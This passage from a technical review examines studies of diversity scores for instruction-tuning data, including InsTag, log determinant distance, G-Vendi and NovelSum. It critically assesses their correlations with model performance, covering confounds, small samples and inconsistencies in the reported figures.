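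*#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test whether diversity scores explain why some datasets train better models. It used ChatGPT to tag requests. For example, ChatGPT tagged a request to list three healthy breakfast foods with "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health". Because there was no fixed list of tags, ChatGPT produced over 100,000 distinct ones, many of them rare or variants of one another.

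The researchers first dropped the tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541, and then standardised capitals, punctuation and word endings, which left 7,157. Next, they used embeddings to merge tags with similar meanings, such as "information request" and "request for information", which left 6,587. Finally, they combined tags that almost always occurred together. GPT-4 checked the results on 2,000 sampled queries and found no wrong tag on 96.1% of them.

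Lu and colleagues measured a dataset's diversity as the share of all tags that appear in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per query. They plotted both measures for 17 public datasets and coloured each point by the AlpacaEval win rate of a model trained on that dataset, where one was available. ShareGPT (conversations that users had with ChatGPT and other chatbots), UltraChat (synthetic conversations) and OpenChat (a subset of ShareGPT with GPT-4's responses) were high on both measures, and their models had some of the best win rates. The researchers concluded that more diverse and complex data gives better performance.

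This is a judgement by eye, with no correlation coefficient. The win rates came from a public leaderboard and an earlier paper, so different teams had trained the models in different ways. Larger datasets also tended to contain more tags, so the chart can't separate the effect of more tags from that of more data.

On the chart, OpenChat has many tags but only about 8,000 conversations. Its model did well on AlpacaEval, but its MT-Bench score of 5.22 was the second lowest of the nine LLaMA models that Lu and colleagues compared with their own. OpenChat therefore supports the case for diversity on AlpacaEval but not on MT-Bench.

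The researchers also used the tags to choose a small dataset of 6,000 examples from a pool of about 306,000. They sorted the pool by number of tags and went down the list, adding each example that had a tag not yet in the set. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on this set scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, while Vicuna, trained on about 125,000 examples, scored 6.39. The difference is hardly larger than the variation between rounds of judging (a standard deviation of 0.04), but matching Vicuna with about a twentieth of the data is still impressive.

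The result is harder to attribute to diversity, because the selected queries were far more complex as well as more varied, averaging 16.56 tags against 4.48 in the pool. A follow-up test compared ten sets of 6,000 examples that all contained every tag but differed in complexity, and MT-Bench scores tended to rise with the number of tags per query. Another test held complexity at 5.0 tags per query and varied the share of tags covered. Scores also rose with coverage, but seemed to level off between about 50% and 90%. A random draw covered 71.9% of tags, in the middle of this plateau, so a moderate increase in coverage from there might not have improved scores.

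### Log determinant distance

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) dealt with two of these problems in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*. They cut most of their datasets to the same size and trained all the models themselves with the same settings. They also proposed a new score, log determinant distance.

Its starting point is a table K of the similarities between all N examples in a dataset. If x_i is the vector that represents example i, scaled to length one, then

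$$K_{ij} = \exp\big(-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2\big)$$

where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical examples have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The next step is to take the determinant of the table, which reduces it to a single number. If each example is drawn as an arrow of length one, with smaller angles between more similar examples, the determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span. For two examples, this volume is the area of a parallelogram, and the determinant is 1 − s², where s is their similarity. It is 1 if the examples have nothing in common and the arrows are at right angles, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0 if they are identical.

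The log determinant is a poor score on its own because it depends heavily on the number of examples. Dolly, which has about 15,000 examples, had a much higher log determinant than datasets of 50,000, even though it was less diverse than they were when all were compared at 15,000 examples. Multiplying every similarity by a constant would also change the score.

Wang and colleagues therefore compare each dataset with an artificial reference of the same size, made of points scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, which they take to be as diverse as a dataset can be. If R is the reference's table of similarities, the score is

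$$LDD = \frac{1}{N}\log\frac{\det(R)}{\det(K)}$$

This is the average amount by which each example falls short of what it could have added to the volume. A smaller distance therefore means a more diverse dataset. For two examples, and a reference pair with nothing in common, the distance is 0.14 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 0.9. An exact duplicate makes it infinite. (Yang and colleagues, who reported minus infinity in this case, appear to have reversed the sign.)

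Wang and colleagues represented each example by the gradient of the model's loss on the response, given the instruction. They had reservations about text embeddings, arguing that those from models like LLaMA are not organised by meaning and that specialised embedding models can process only short texts. A full gradient for LLaMA-7B has billions of entries, so they compressed it to 4,096 numbers using random projections that roughly preserve distances.

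They scaled each gradient to length one because differences in raw length can outweigh everything else. In their early trials, methods that selected for diverse raw gradients mostly picked examples with short responses or unusually large gradients. Scaling removes the size of the change an example would make to the model's weights and keeps only its direction.

### The correlation across nine datasets

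The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on nine instruction datasets, using 50,000 examples from each except Dolly and OASST2, which are smaller. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions with those of DaVinci003. The more diverse datasets, which have a smaller log determinant distance, tended to produce better models. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between distance and win rate were both −0.85, which suggests that the result does not come from one extreme dataset.

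The same formula did not give a useful predictor when applied to embeddings from LLaMA or from MPNet, a smaller model that reads text without generating it. The MPNet embeddings covered only the instructions, so that version of the score could not reflect differences between responses.

Nine datasets are not many. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is the Fisher transformation, which converts the correlation r to

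$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For n independent data points, z is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 0.85 gives z = 1.26, and with nine points the standard deviation is 0.41. The 95% interval for z is 0.46 to 2.06, which converts back to correlations from about 0.43 to 0.97. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in win rates that diversity could account for, which ranges from 18% to 94%.

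The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the calculation assumes that the datasets are independent and some are closely related. WizardLM, for example, includes Alpaca's instructions rewritten to be harder. The gradient was also the most successful of three representations tried on the same datasets, and picking the best of several tends to overstate how well it works. The paper names ten instruction datasets in its setup but reports the correlation for nine. With so few points, one more dataset could change the correlation noticeably.

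### Stronger teachers and longer answers

Even if the correlation is real, the more diverse datasets had other advantages. Many instruction datasets are "distilled", meaning that an existing language model, the teacher, wrote the responses. Wang and colleagues found that distilling responses from a capable model raised a dataset's score on their diversity measure, and that a better teacher raised it further. They present this as advice on how to make data more diverse, but it is also a serious confound. Stronger teachers write better responses, and a model trained to imitate better responses should win more comparisons whether or not the data is more varied.

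GPT4-Alpaca pairs the instructions in Alpaca with new responses from GPT-4. Any difference in diversity between the two datasets, or between the models trained on them, must therefore come from the responses. If GPT4-Alpaca has the higher diversity score and produces the better model, this comparison can't separate the effect of the responses' variety from the effect of their quality.

Response length is another confound. Wang and colleagues report detailed results for Alpaca and UltraChat, and UltraChat ranked higher on their diversity score.

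| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate | Average answer (tokens) | Average on five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21% | 91 | 23.0 |
| UltraChat | 64% | 215 | 22.9 |

The UltraChat model won three times as often, but its answers were more than twice as long, and these win rates are not corrected for length. In another experiment, the researchers crudely corrected for length by dividing the win rate by answer length. Doing the same here reduces UltraChat's advantage from about 200% to about 29%. This may well overcorrect, since some of the extra length could be useful to the reader. The more diverse dataset brought no improvement on the five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding, which do not reward length in the same way.

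Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favors long answers. Their experiments on selecting subsets are consistent with this, since choosing the examples with the longest responses raised the win rate more than choosing for diversity did. They don't report the correlation across datasets after adjusting for length. Nine data points would in any case be too few to adjust for everything at once, because a regression on diversity, response length and the strength of the teacher has to estimate four numbers, including the intercept.

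The researchers also scored four preference datasets and were surprised to find them more diverse overall than the instruction datasets. One of the preference datasets, UltraFeedback, takes its prompts partly from FLAN and UltraChat. However, for instruction data they computed the gradient of the model's loss on a single response, while for preference data they used the odds of the preferred response over the worse one. The higher diversity could come from this change of formula as easily as from the data.

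### Seven datasets from the same teachers

One solution to the teacher problem is to have the same models write every dataset. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They wanted to separate two ways a dataset can differ from a reference. It may contain things unlike anything in the reference (low fidelity), or it may resemble only part of the reference (low diversity).

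Their method imagines each dataset as a set of equal weights placed at its examples' embeddings. Let W be the least average distance over which one must move the dataset's weights to reproduce the reference, and let M be the average distance from each example to its nearest neighbour in the reference. Dividing by κ, the average distance between examples in the reference, puts both on a common scale:

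$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-M/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-M)/\kappa}$$

Suppose the reference has examples at 0 and 10 on a line. Then κ is 5, because the average includes each example's distance of zero from itself. A dataset with two examples at 0 has perfect fidelity, because both coincide with a reference example. But reproducing the reference means moving one of them to 10, so W is 5 and diversity is 0.37. A dataset with examples at 1 and 9 has a diversity of 1 and a fidelity of 0.82. This definition of diversity is closer to coverage than to dispersion, and it also accounts for proportions.

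The researchers made seven datasets of about equal size from GSM8K's roughly 7,400 training problems. For each dataset, GPT-4.1 wrote variations on a small share of the problems, and a newer OpenAI model wrote the solutions. The narrowest dataset used 0.1% of the problems, or about seven, with 999 variations each, and the broadest used 10%, with nine variations each. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset and measured its accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

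Diversity had a correlation of 0.973 with accuracy (95% confidence interval about 0.82 to just under 1, using the Fisher transformation). The correlation for fidelity was −0.670 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099), but its interval runs from −0.95 to 0.17, so the experiment can't rule out a strong negative relationship.

The experiment gives good evidence that the variety of seed problems affects accuracy, because the researchers deliberately varied it while keeping dataset size and teachers the same. Each dataset included its seeds, so the broader ones contained more of GSM8K's original problems, which could also have affected accuracy. However, another dataset, with one variation on every GSM8K training problem and no originals, trained a better model than the GSM8K training set did.

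This is much weaker evidence for the diversity score. All seven datasets came from varying one thing, the share of problems used as seeds. Accuracy and the diversity score both rose with that share, so the two were almost bound to correlate. A simple count of the seeds, or any other number that rises steadily with their share, could have predicted accuracy about as well. The reference used to compute the score also gave it an advantage, because Wang, Manole and colleagues generated that reference from the full GSM8K training set and the test used GSM8K problems too. A developer of a general assistant has no comparable reference for everything that users might ask. The outcome was also the share of correct answers in school mathematics, which is quite different from following open-ended instructions and even further from safety.

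### G-Vendi and 300 training runs

The largest study of this kind is by Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, who trained over 300 models. Their score, G-Vendi, is the Vendi Score computed from normalised gradients instead of embeddings. They justify the use of gradients with an approximation from earlier work. If ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient for a training example z, then training on z reduces the loss on a test example z′ by an amount roughly proportional to

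$$\nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

A training example thus helps most with test questions whose gradients point the same way. When the test questions aren't known in advance, it is sensible to use training examples whose gradients point in many different directions. A small model can supply the gradients, so the score takes fairly little compute to calculate. Jung and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters.

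They had a single model generate 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 training sets from these pools and tested the models trained on them on benchmarks that differed from the data used to prompt the generator. The Spearman correlation between G-Vendi and performance was 0.90 for mathematics and 0.89 for inference. For the Vendi Score on embeddings, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.84.

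These correlations are based on far more data than nine datasets provide, but the researchers had to widen the range of diversity to get them. Random draws from one pool have similar diversity, so they built some sets from near neighbours and others by sampling evenly across clusters. The relationship was also weaker on test problems similar to the data used to prompt the generator. On those problems, very low diversity still hurt performance, but above a certain level, more diversity did not necessarily help.

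In another experiment, Jung and colleagues built two mathematics datasets with the same teacher. The generator wrote new problems from seed problems and personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people meant to vary the topics. One dataset used many seeds and few personas, and the other used few seeds and many personas. The table shows results for samples of 10,000 examples. Performance is given as a percentage of the performance of a model trained on a much larger pool.

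| Dataset | Seed problems | Personas | Relative performance | G-Vendi | Vendi on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 100 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona | 100 | 10,000 | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

G-Vendi ranked the two datasets correctly and the embedding version did not. A new persona changes a problem's setting but often not the method of solving it, so it adds variety that embeddings detect but that does little to improve the model's mathematics. This fits the earlier finding by Wang, Shen and colleagues that gradients predicted win rates and embeddings did not. The comparison covers only two datasets, however, and variety in reasoning methods may matter less for a model that writes letters or gives advice.

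Jung and colleagues also generated about a million mathematics problems, favoring sparse regions of gradient space, and had a 32-billion-parameter teacher write the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 75.25% on seven difficult benchmarks. A model of the same size from DeepSeek, whose teacher had 671 billion parameters, averaged 72.80%. Diverse data from a weaker teacher can therefore train a model at least as well as data from a much stronger one. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the two models also learned from different problems.

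The researchers write that G-Vendi's strong correlation appears only when data quality is tightly controlled, and that the score should not be the only basis for comparing two datasets produced by entirely different processes. Alpaca and UltraChat are two such datasets, as are most of the public datasets a developer would have to choose between.

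## Do diversity scores predict results among subsets of the same data?

Public datasets differ in teacher, response length and quality as well as in diversity. Subsets of a single pool share most of these traits, so comparing them is a fairer test of a diversity score. Yang and colleagues presented the most thorough comparison of this kind at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. They report a correlation of 0.97 between their diversity score, NovelSum, and the performance of the trained models. However, almost half of the datasets used to calculate this correlation consist of repeated examples.

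### How the datasets were built

The pool combined three instruction collections, WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat. Yang and colleagues chose 10,000 examples at a time from it, using six strategies.

| Strategy | How it chooses examples |
|---|---|
| Random | Draws them by chance |
| K-means | Sorts the pool into 100 or 1,000 clusters and draws equally from each |
| K-Center-Greedy | Repeatedly adds the example farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen |
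| Repr Filter | Adds a random example if it is far enough from all those already chosen |
| QDIT | Repeatedly adds the example that most improves the facility location score |
| Farthest | Takes the examples with the greatest total distance from all the others |

Repr Filter is the distance filter from DEITA, and QDIT is Bukharin and colleagues' method without its quality score. None of the strategies selected data by quality, so the researchers assume average quality was similar across the subsets.

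The researchers added two other kinds of dataset to widen the range. Five were random draws, each from a single collection: the three in the pool, plus Alpaca and Dolly. They made the others deliberately repetitive by taking m distinct examples, with m ranging from 1 to 5,000, and copying each one 10,000/m times. At m = 1, the model saw the same example 10,000 times in each of three passes through the data.

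They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and graded it on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge. They used the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate and checked that the models' answers were of similar average length, so length bias is less of a worry here than in most of the earlier studies. To combine the benchmarks, they converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average, and added the two:

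$$P = z_{\text{MT-Bench}} + z_{\text{AlpacaEval}}$$

The paper reports 53 datasets. Its appendix lists 50 training runs, not counting three for a selection method that the correlations leave out. Of those 50 runs, 24 used the repetitive datasets. The three QDIT runs also used the same dataset, because the method always picks the same examples, and differed only in the random training seed. The researchers then repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Qwen-2.5-7B, using 25 runs, ten of them on repetitive data.

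### The correlations

Yang and colleagues evaluate each diversity score by the average of its Pearson and Spearman correlations with performance. This average is an unusual statistic, but they also report the two correlations separately for LLaMA.

| Score | Qwen, average | LLaMA, average | LLaMA, Spearman | LLaMA, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
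| Radius | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Summed Euclidean distance | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Vendi Score | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Facility location | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Summed cosine distance | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Log determinant distance | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
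| Type-token ratio | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| vocd-D | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.43 |

Three of these scores are new to this report. The vocd-D score refines the type-token ratio by computing it for samples of several lengths and fitting a curve to the results. Cluster inertia sorts a dataset into 200 clusters and adds up the squared distances between each example and the centre of its cluster. Radius treats the embeddings as a cloud of points and measures the cloud's typical width across all dimensions.

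The two vocabulary scores correlate slightly negatively with performance, which is unsurprising given that one example copied 10,000 times has a higher type-token ratio than a random draw. Nearly all the other scores look useful on LLaMA. Most of them predict performance less well on Qwen, and facility location barely predicts it at all. A developer who validated facility location on LLaMA therefore couldn't have relied on it for Qwen.

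The researchers attribute the weaknesses of the older scores to particular strategies. Scores based on coverage underrate K-Center-Greedy and Farthest. The Farthest datasets, made of the pool's outliers, have very low facility location scores, yet LLaMA performed about as well after training on them as on a random draw (a combined performance of 1.22 against 1.20). Scores based on dispersion underrate K-means and QDIT, which take more examples from crowded parts of the pool but still produce good models.

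### How NovelSum works

NovelSum adjusts the summed distance in two ways. Both start from the cosine distance d between the embeddings of two examples.

The first adjustment gives more weight to near neighbours. For each example x_i, it ranks all the other examples by distance and divides each distance by its rank. The nearest neighbour's distance counts in full, the second nearest's for half, the third nearest's for a third, and so on. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the ten nearest neighbours carry about 30% of the total weight, although they are only 0.1% of the examples.

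The new weights fix the fault in the earlier example of four points on a line, two at 0 and two at 10. Replacing one of the copies at 0 with a new example at 3 made the dataset more varied but lowered its summed distance. Under the new weights, each of the original four examples contributes 0/1 + 10/2 + 10/3, or 8.33, for a total of 33.3. After the replacement, the example at 0 contributes 11.33, the one at 3 contributes 8.83, and the two at 10 contribute 6.83 each. The total now rises slightly, to 33.8, as it should when the dataset becomes more varied.

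The other adjustment concerns how crowded the pool is. Yang and colleagues argue that in fields such as mathematics and code, two examples can look very similar and still teach different things. They therefore count a distance for more when it leads to an example in a dense region. If N_k(x_j) is the kth nearest neighbour of x_j in the whole pool, the density factor is

$$\sigma(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(x_j, N_k(x_j)\big)}$$

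with K = 10. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of a mathematics problem are all at a distance of 0.1, and those of a recipe are all at 0.4. The sums are 1 and 4, so the density factors are 1 and 0.25.

Putting the two adjustments together, and writing π_i(j) for the rank of x_j among the neighbours of x_i, gives

$$\text{NovelSum}(X) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

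The exponents α and β set the strength of each adjustment. The researchers used α = 1 and β = 0.5. With β = 0.5, the density factors in the example become 1 and 0.5, so a given distance to the mathematics problem counts twice as much as the same distance to the recipe.

The density factor depends on the assumption that crowded regions are rich in information. A region could also be crowded because the pool contains hundreds of slight variations on one template, and the formula would still give a subset a higher score for including them.

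To illustrate NovelSum, the researchers scattered 150 points on a plane and made three selections of 20. The first had two tight clusters, the second had points far apart, and the third had distinct points that also followed the density of the pool. The researchers expected diversity to increase in that order, and the NovelSum scores did. Summed distance gave the first and third selections about the same score. The example shows that NovelSum measures diversity as its designers intended, but no model was trained on the points, so it can't show whether that kind of diversity predicts results.

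### Without the repetitive datasets

A few terrible datasets can account for most of a high Pearson correlation, and its formula shows why. For a score x and performance y, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

A dataset far below average on both measures adds a large positive term to the top of this fraction and can outweigh all the others.

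In their main results, Yang and colleagues report averages for ten kinds of dataset: five selected from the full pool, each by a different strategy (every strategy except Farthest), four single collections, and one repetitive dataset with 100 distinct examples. Here are the LLaMA figures for three of the scores.

| Dataset | Performance | NovelSum | Vendi Score (millions) | Facility location (thousands) |
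|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1.32 | 0.693 | 17.0 | 299 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 1.31 | 0.687 | 25.3 | 273 |
| QDIT | 1.25 | 0.673 | 15.9 | 299 |
| Random | 1.20 | 0.675 | 16.1 | 299 |
| Repr Filter | 1.05 | 0.671 | 22.3 | 286 |
| ShareGPT only | 0.83 | 0.628 | 17.0 | 283 |
| WizardLM only | 0.72 | 0.591 | 14.4 | 288 |
| Alpaca only | 0.07 | 0.572 | 13.2 | 283 |
| Dolly only | −0.14 | 0.500 | 14.4 | 259 |
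| 100 examples, copied | −1.35 | 0.461 | 0.5 | 252 |

Across all ten rows, the Vendi Score has a correlation of 0.86 with performance. The repetitive dataset alone contributes about 69% of that correlation's numerator. The first five rows are the realistic options for choosing 10,000 examples from the same pool, and the correlations for those five alone are very different.

| Score | LLaMA, all ten | LLaMA, five strategies | Qwen, all ten | Qwen, five strategies |
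|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Vendi Score | 0.86 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Summed cosine distance | 0.39 | −0.07 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Facility location | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.83 |

On LLaMA, the correlations for the Vendi Score and facility location are close to zero. These scores separated good datasets from terrible ones but did not identify the best of the good ones. Adding Farthest and counting the two versions of K-means separately makes little difference. Over the resulting seven rows, the correlations are 0.75 for NovelSum, −0.16 for the Vendi Score and 0.11 for facility location.

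On Qwen, the strategies that scored higher on facility location, a measure of coverage, tended to produce worse models. Of the five strategies, K-Center-Greedy and Repr Filter, which spread the examples out, had the lowest coverage but produced the best models. The worst results came from the random draw, which tied for the highest coverage.

NovelSum is the only one of the four measures that correlates strongly with results across the five strategies on both models. The best strategy on each model (K-means for LLaMA and K-Center-Greedy for Qwen) also had the highest NovelSum score. This counts in NovelSum's favor because the best strategy differed between the models.

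With only five points, though, the correlation of 0.79 is weak evidence. Its 95% interval, using the Fisher transformation as before, is about −0.30 to 0.99. The five strategies also differ very little in performance. On LLaMA, they range from 1.05 to 1.32, whereas the full set of datasets ranges from −6.36 to 1.35. The paper doesn't report how much performance varied between runs of the same strategy, so some of the differences among the five may be noise.

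### Performance figures that disagree

Some of the paper's performance figures conflict. For QDIT on Qwen, the main results give a combined performance of 1.23 and the appendix gives 1.00. The benchmark scores in the appendix fit 1.00 better. With that figure, the correlations with performance across the five Qwen strategies become 0.97 for NovelSum, 0.97 for summed cosine distance and −0.95 for facility location. NovelSum would then rank the five strategies correctly on both models, except that it swaps QDIT and the random draw, which it scored almost equally. A random ordering would do this well on one model about 4% of the time. But summed cosine distance did equally well on Qwen.

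A more serious conflict affects the single collections. The Qwen model trained only on ShareGPT had the highest Qwen scores on both benchmarks, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 82.4% and an MT-Bench score of 7.91. K-Center-Greedy had 81.6% and 7.90. Yet the paper gives ShareGPT a combined performance of 0.07 and K-Center-Greedy 1.45. This is impossible if the researchers standardised all the results together, because a model ahead on both benchmarks must have the higher sum. The figures for the five single collections are consistent with one another, so the researchers may have standardised them separately.

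Restandardising the benchmark scores for the ten kinds of dataset lowers NovelSum's Pearson correlation from 0.96 to about 0.91 on LLaMA, but from 0.93 to about 0.68 on Qwen. On Qwen, NovelSum still correlates more strongly than summed cosine distance (0.51), facility location (0.20) and the Vendi Score (0.18). The calculations for the five strategies don't change, because they include no single collections.

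The ShareGPT result also weakens Yang and colleagues' conclusion, based on NovelSum, that the combined pool is a better source than any single collection. On Qwen, a random sample from the pool had a higher NovelSum score than one from ShareGPT (0.408 against 0.392), but the ShareGPT model had better benchmark scores. This was a single run, so the ShareGPT model's advantage may be due to chance.

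The results for the repetitive LLaMA datasets also have a problem, because some of the appendix's rows are probably in the wrong order. The appendix reports that a model trained on 5,000 examples copied twice did much worse (−0.98) than one trained on 100 examples copied 100 times (0.05). That would be very strange, and the main results give −1.35 for the 100 examples. On Qwen, the model trained on 5,000 examples copied twice scored 0.81, only slightly below the 0.87 for 10,000 distinct examples.

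### How much depends on the settings

NovelSum has two adjustable exponents, α and β, while most of the older scores in the comparison have none. Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations. The table shows some of them, with the average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations for each.

| Proximity exponent α | Density exponent β | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
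| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

Setting α to 0 removes the extra weight on near neighbours and lowers the LLaMA correlation to 0.55. Plain summed cosine distance, which has neither adjustment, reaches 0.76, so adjusting for density alone made the score worse. Setting β to 0 removes the density factor and lowers the LLaMA correlation much less. The drop is larger on Qwen, to 0.73, which is slightly below the 0.76 for cluster inertia. Doubling β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the correlation to 0.76 on LLaMA and 0.37 on Qwen.

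NovelSum's chosen settings gave the highest LLaMA correlation of all 17 combinations, as one would expect if the researchers had tuned the score on those results. So 0.97 probably overstates how well NovelSum would do on new datasets. The older scores had no such advantage. For instance, a different order of the Vendi Score might have done better than the one tested.

The Qwen results partly address this criticism. The same exponents gave 0.90 on Qwen, close to the best of any combination (0.91), so they did not work only on LLaMA. Small changes also did little harm, since values of α from 0.8 to 1.2 all gave at least 0.91 on LLaMA and 0.85 on Qwen. But the Qwen experiment used the same pool, strategies and two benchmarks, so it tests the settings on another model but not on other data.

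Yang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that improper values greatly reduce the score's reliability, but in the published version, which lists more combinations, they wrote that this sensitivity may not be a major obstacle. Both descriptions are fair. The published settings probably work for similar data, but a developer in a narrow field such as medicine might need to adjust them, and would have to train a good number of models to find out.

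The correlation also depends on the embedding model. On LLaMA, it was 0.97 with LLaMA's own embeddings and 0.90 with those of BERT-base, an older and much smaller model. On Qwen, it was 0.90 with Qwen's own embeddings, 0.81 with LLaMA-3's and 0.64 with BERT's. The researchers suggest that the score works best when the model being trained also supplies the embeddings, probably because the distances then reflect how that model represents the data. A dataset would then need a separate score for each model, rather than one published score.

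### Selecting data with NovelSum

All of this evidence is correlational, but Yang and colleagues also tested whether deliberately raising NovelSum improves the model. Their selection method, NovelSelect, builds a dataset one example at a time, always adding the remaining example with the greatest weighted distance from those already chosen. Choosing 10,000 examples took less than an hour on one processor.

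The table gives the results on LLaMA, averaged over three runs (six for K-means).

| Strategy | Combined performance | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSelect | 1.55 | 78.07% | 6.47 |
| K-means | 1.32 | 75.46% | 6.33 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 1.31 | 75.30% | 6.33 |
| QDIT | 1.25 | 75.91% | 6.21 |
| Random | 1.20 | 75.47% | 6.18 |
| Repr Filter | 1.05 | 72.57% | 6.17 |

NovelSelect beat the random baseline on both benchmarks, by about three times the margin of the next best method. This is better evidence for NovelSum than the correlations are. The NovelSelect datasets had a NovelSum of 0.762, well above the 0.693 of K-means, so they were expected to train the best models, and they did. Repetitive datasets also could not have produced this result.

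The size of the advantage is uncertain. A single win rate near 75% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the gain over random selection was 2.6 points. The comparison is more precise than that standard error suggests, because it averages three runs and uses the same instructions for every model, but the paper gives no margins of error. The researchers did not try NovelSelect on Qwen, and on LLaMA they used the same pool, base model and benchmarks as in the experiments that favored the exponents.

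The result is also hard to attribute to NovelSum in particular, because the NovelSelect datasets had the highest summed cosine distance, Vendi Score and cluster inertia of all the LLaMA datasets as well. Their examples were farther apart on average (0.821) than those of the Farthest strategy (0.789), while their facility location score was as low as that of K-Center-Greedy. The method therefore mostly increases dispersion, although it was designed to balance distance against the density of the pool. K-Center-Greedy also increases dispersion, but it gained only 0.11 over random selection. Some part of the NovelSum formula may therefore help, but confirming this would require a comparison with a method that maximises one of the other scores.

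In the earlier evidence for DEITA, the sorted list may have helped Repr Filter. Yang and colleagues applied the filter to examples in random order, and it did worse than random selection on LLaMA but better on Qwen (1.35 against 0.87). The filter doesn't seem to need a sorted list to help, but whether it helps depends on the model and perhaps on the threshold, which the researchers set separately for each model.

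### Later evidence

No independent group appears to have repeated the NovelSum experiment on instruction data, though other researchers have started to use the score. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports NovelSum and six other diversity scores for subsets of pretraining data. The paper's own selection method ranks first on all seven, with a NovelSum of 0.640 against 0.611 to 0.627 for four alternatives. Because the same method ranks first on every score, the comparison can't show which score is the better predictor. The subsets also come from pretraining data, so the findings may not apply to sets of a few thousand instructions.

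Li and colleagues had earlier measured how diversity scores correlated with performance, also using datasets of 10,000 examples each. The strongest correlation was 0.73, for response length, followed by 0.58 for the entropy of the words in the responses. Neither is close to 0.97, but the results are not directly comparable because the studies chose their datasets differently, and the range of datasets strongly affects the correlation.

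Two 2026 studies compare ways of selecting data without relying on NovelSum. *EvoSelect*, which adapts models to particular tasks, found that selecting for diversity alone gave inconsistent results, often worse than training on all the data. Its method, which combines diversity with an estimate of how much each example helps on the target task, did better than training on all the data. These results fit the earlier comparison between LIMA and specialised datasets.

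*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) is more favorable to diversity. It selects subsets of large public SFT datasets, including OpenThoughts3, and compares the resulting models after reinforcement learning. Its own selection method represents each example as a "topology fingerprint" of 96 numbers. The baselines include random selection and methods that pick examples far apart in embedding or gradient space. Testing after reinforcement learning is closer to how developers now build assistants than the procedure of Yang and colleagues, who stopped after SFT. The dataset that looks best after SFT may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

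## Does it matter whether prompts or responses are diverse?

Developers often compute diversity scores from the prompts alone, although in SFT the model usually learns to produce only the responses. Li and colleagues (AAAI, March 2026) therefore varied prompts and responses separately. Diversity helped most when it came from varied vocabulary in the responses. But average response length, which isn't really a measure of diversity, predicted performance better than any other standard score they tested.

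### Six ways to vary the same data

Li and colleagues took their prompts from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA and had 117,000 left after cleaning. They replaced the original responses with new ones from a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron. This removes the differences between teachers that complicate comparisons of public datasets.

They then controlled diversity at three levels, which from coarsest to finest are topic, tag and token. For topics, they sorted the examples into about 2,000 clusters by their embeddings. For tags, they followed the InsTag method, with about 5,000 groups of tags. For tokens, they counted only those that appear between 10 and 500 times in the data, reasoning that more common ones are mostly function words and word endings, and rarer ones are mostly names, loanwords or typos. Each level can apply to prompts or to responses, which gives six strategies.

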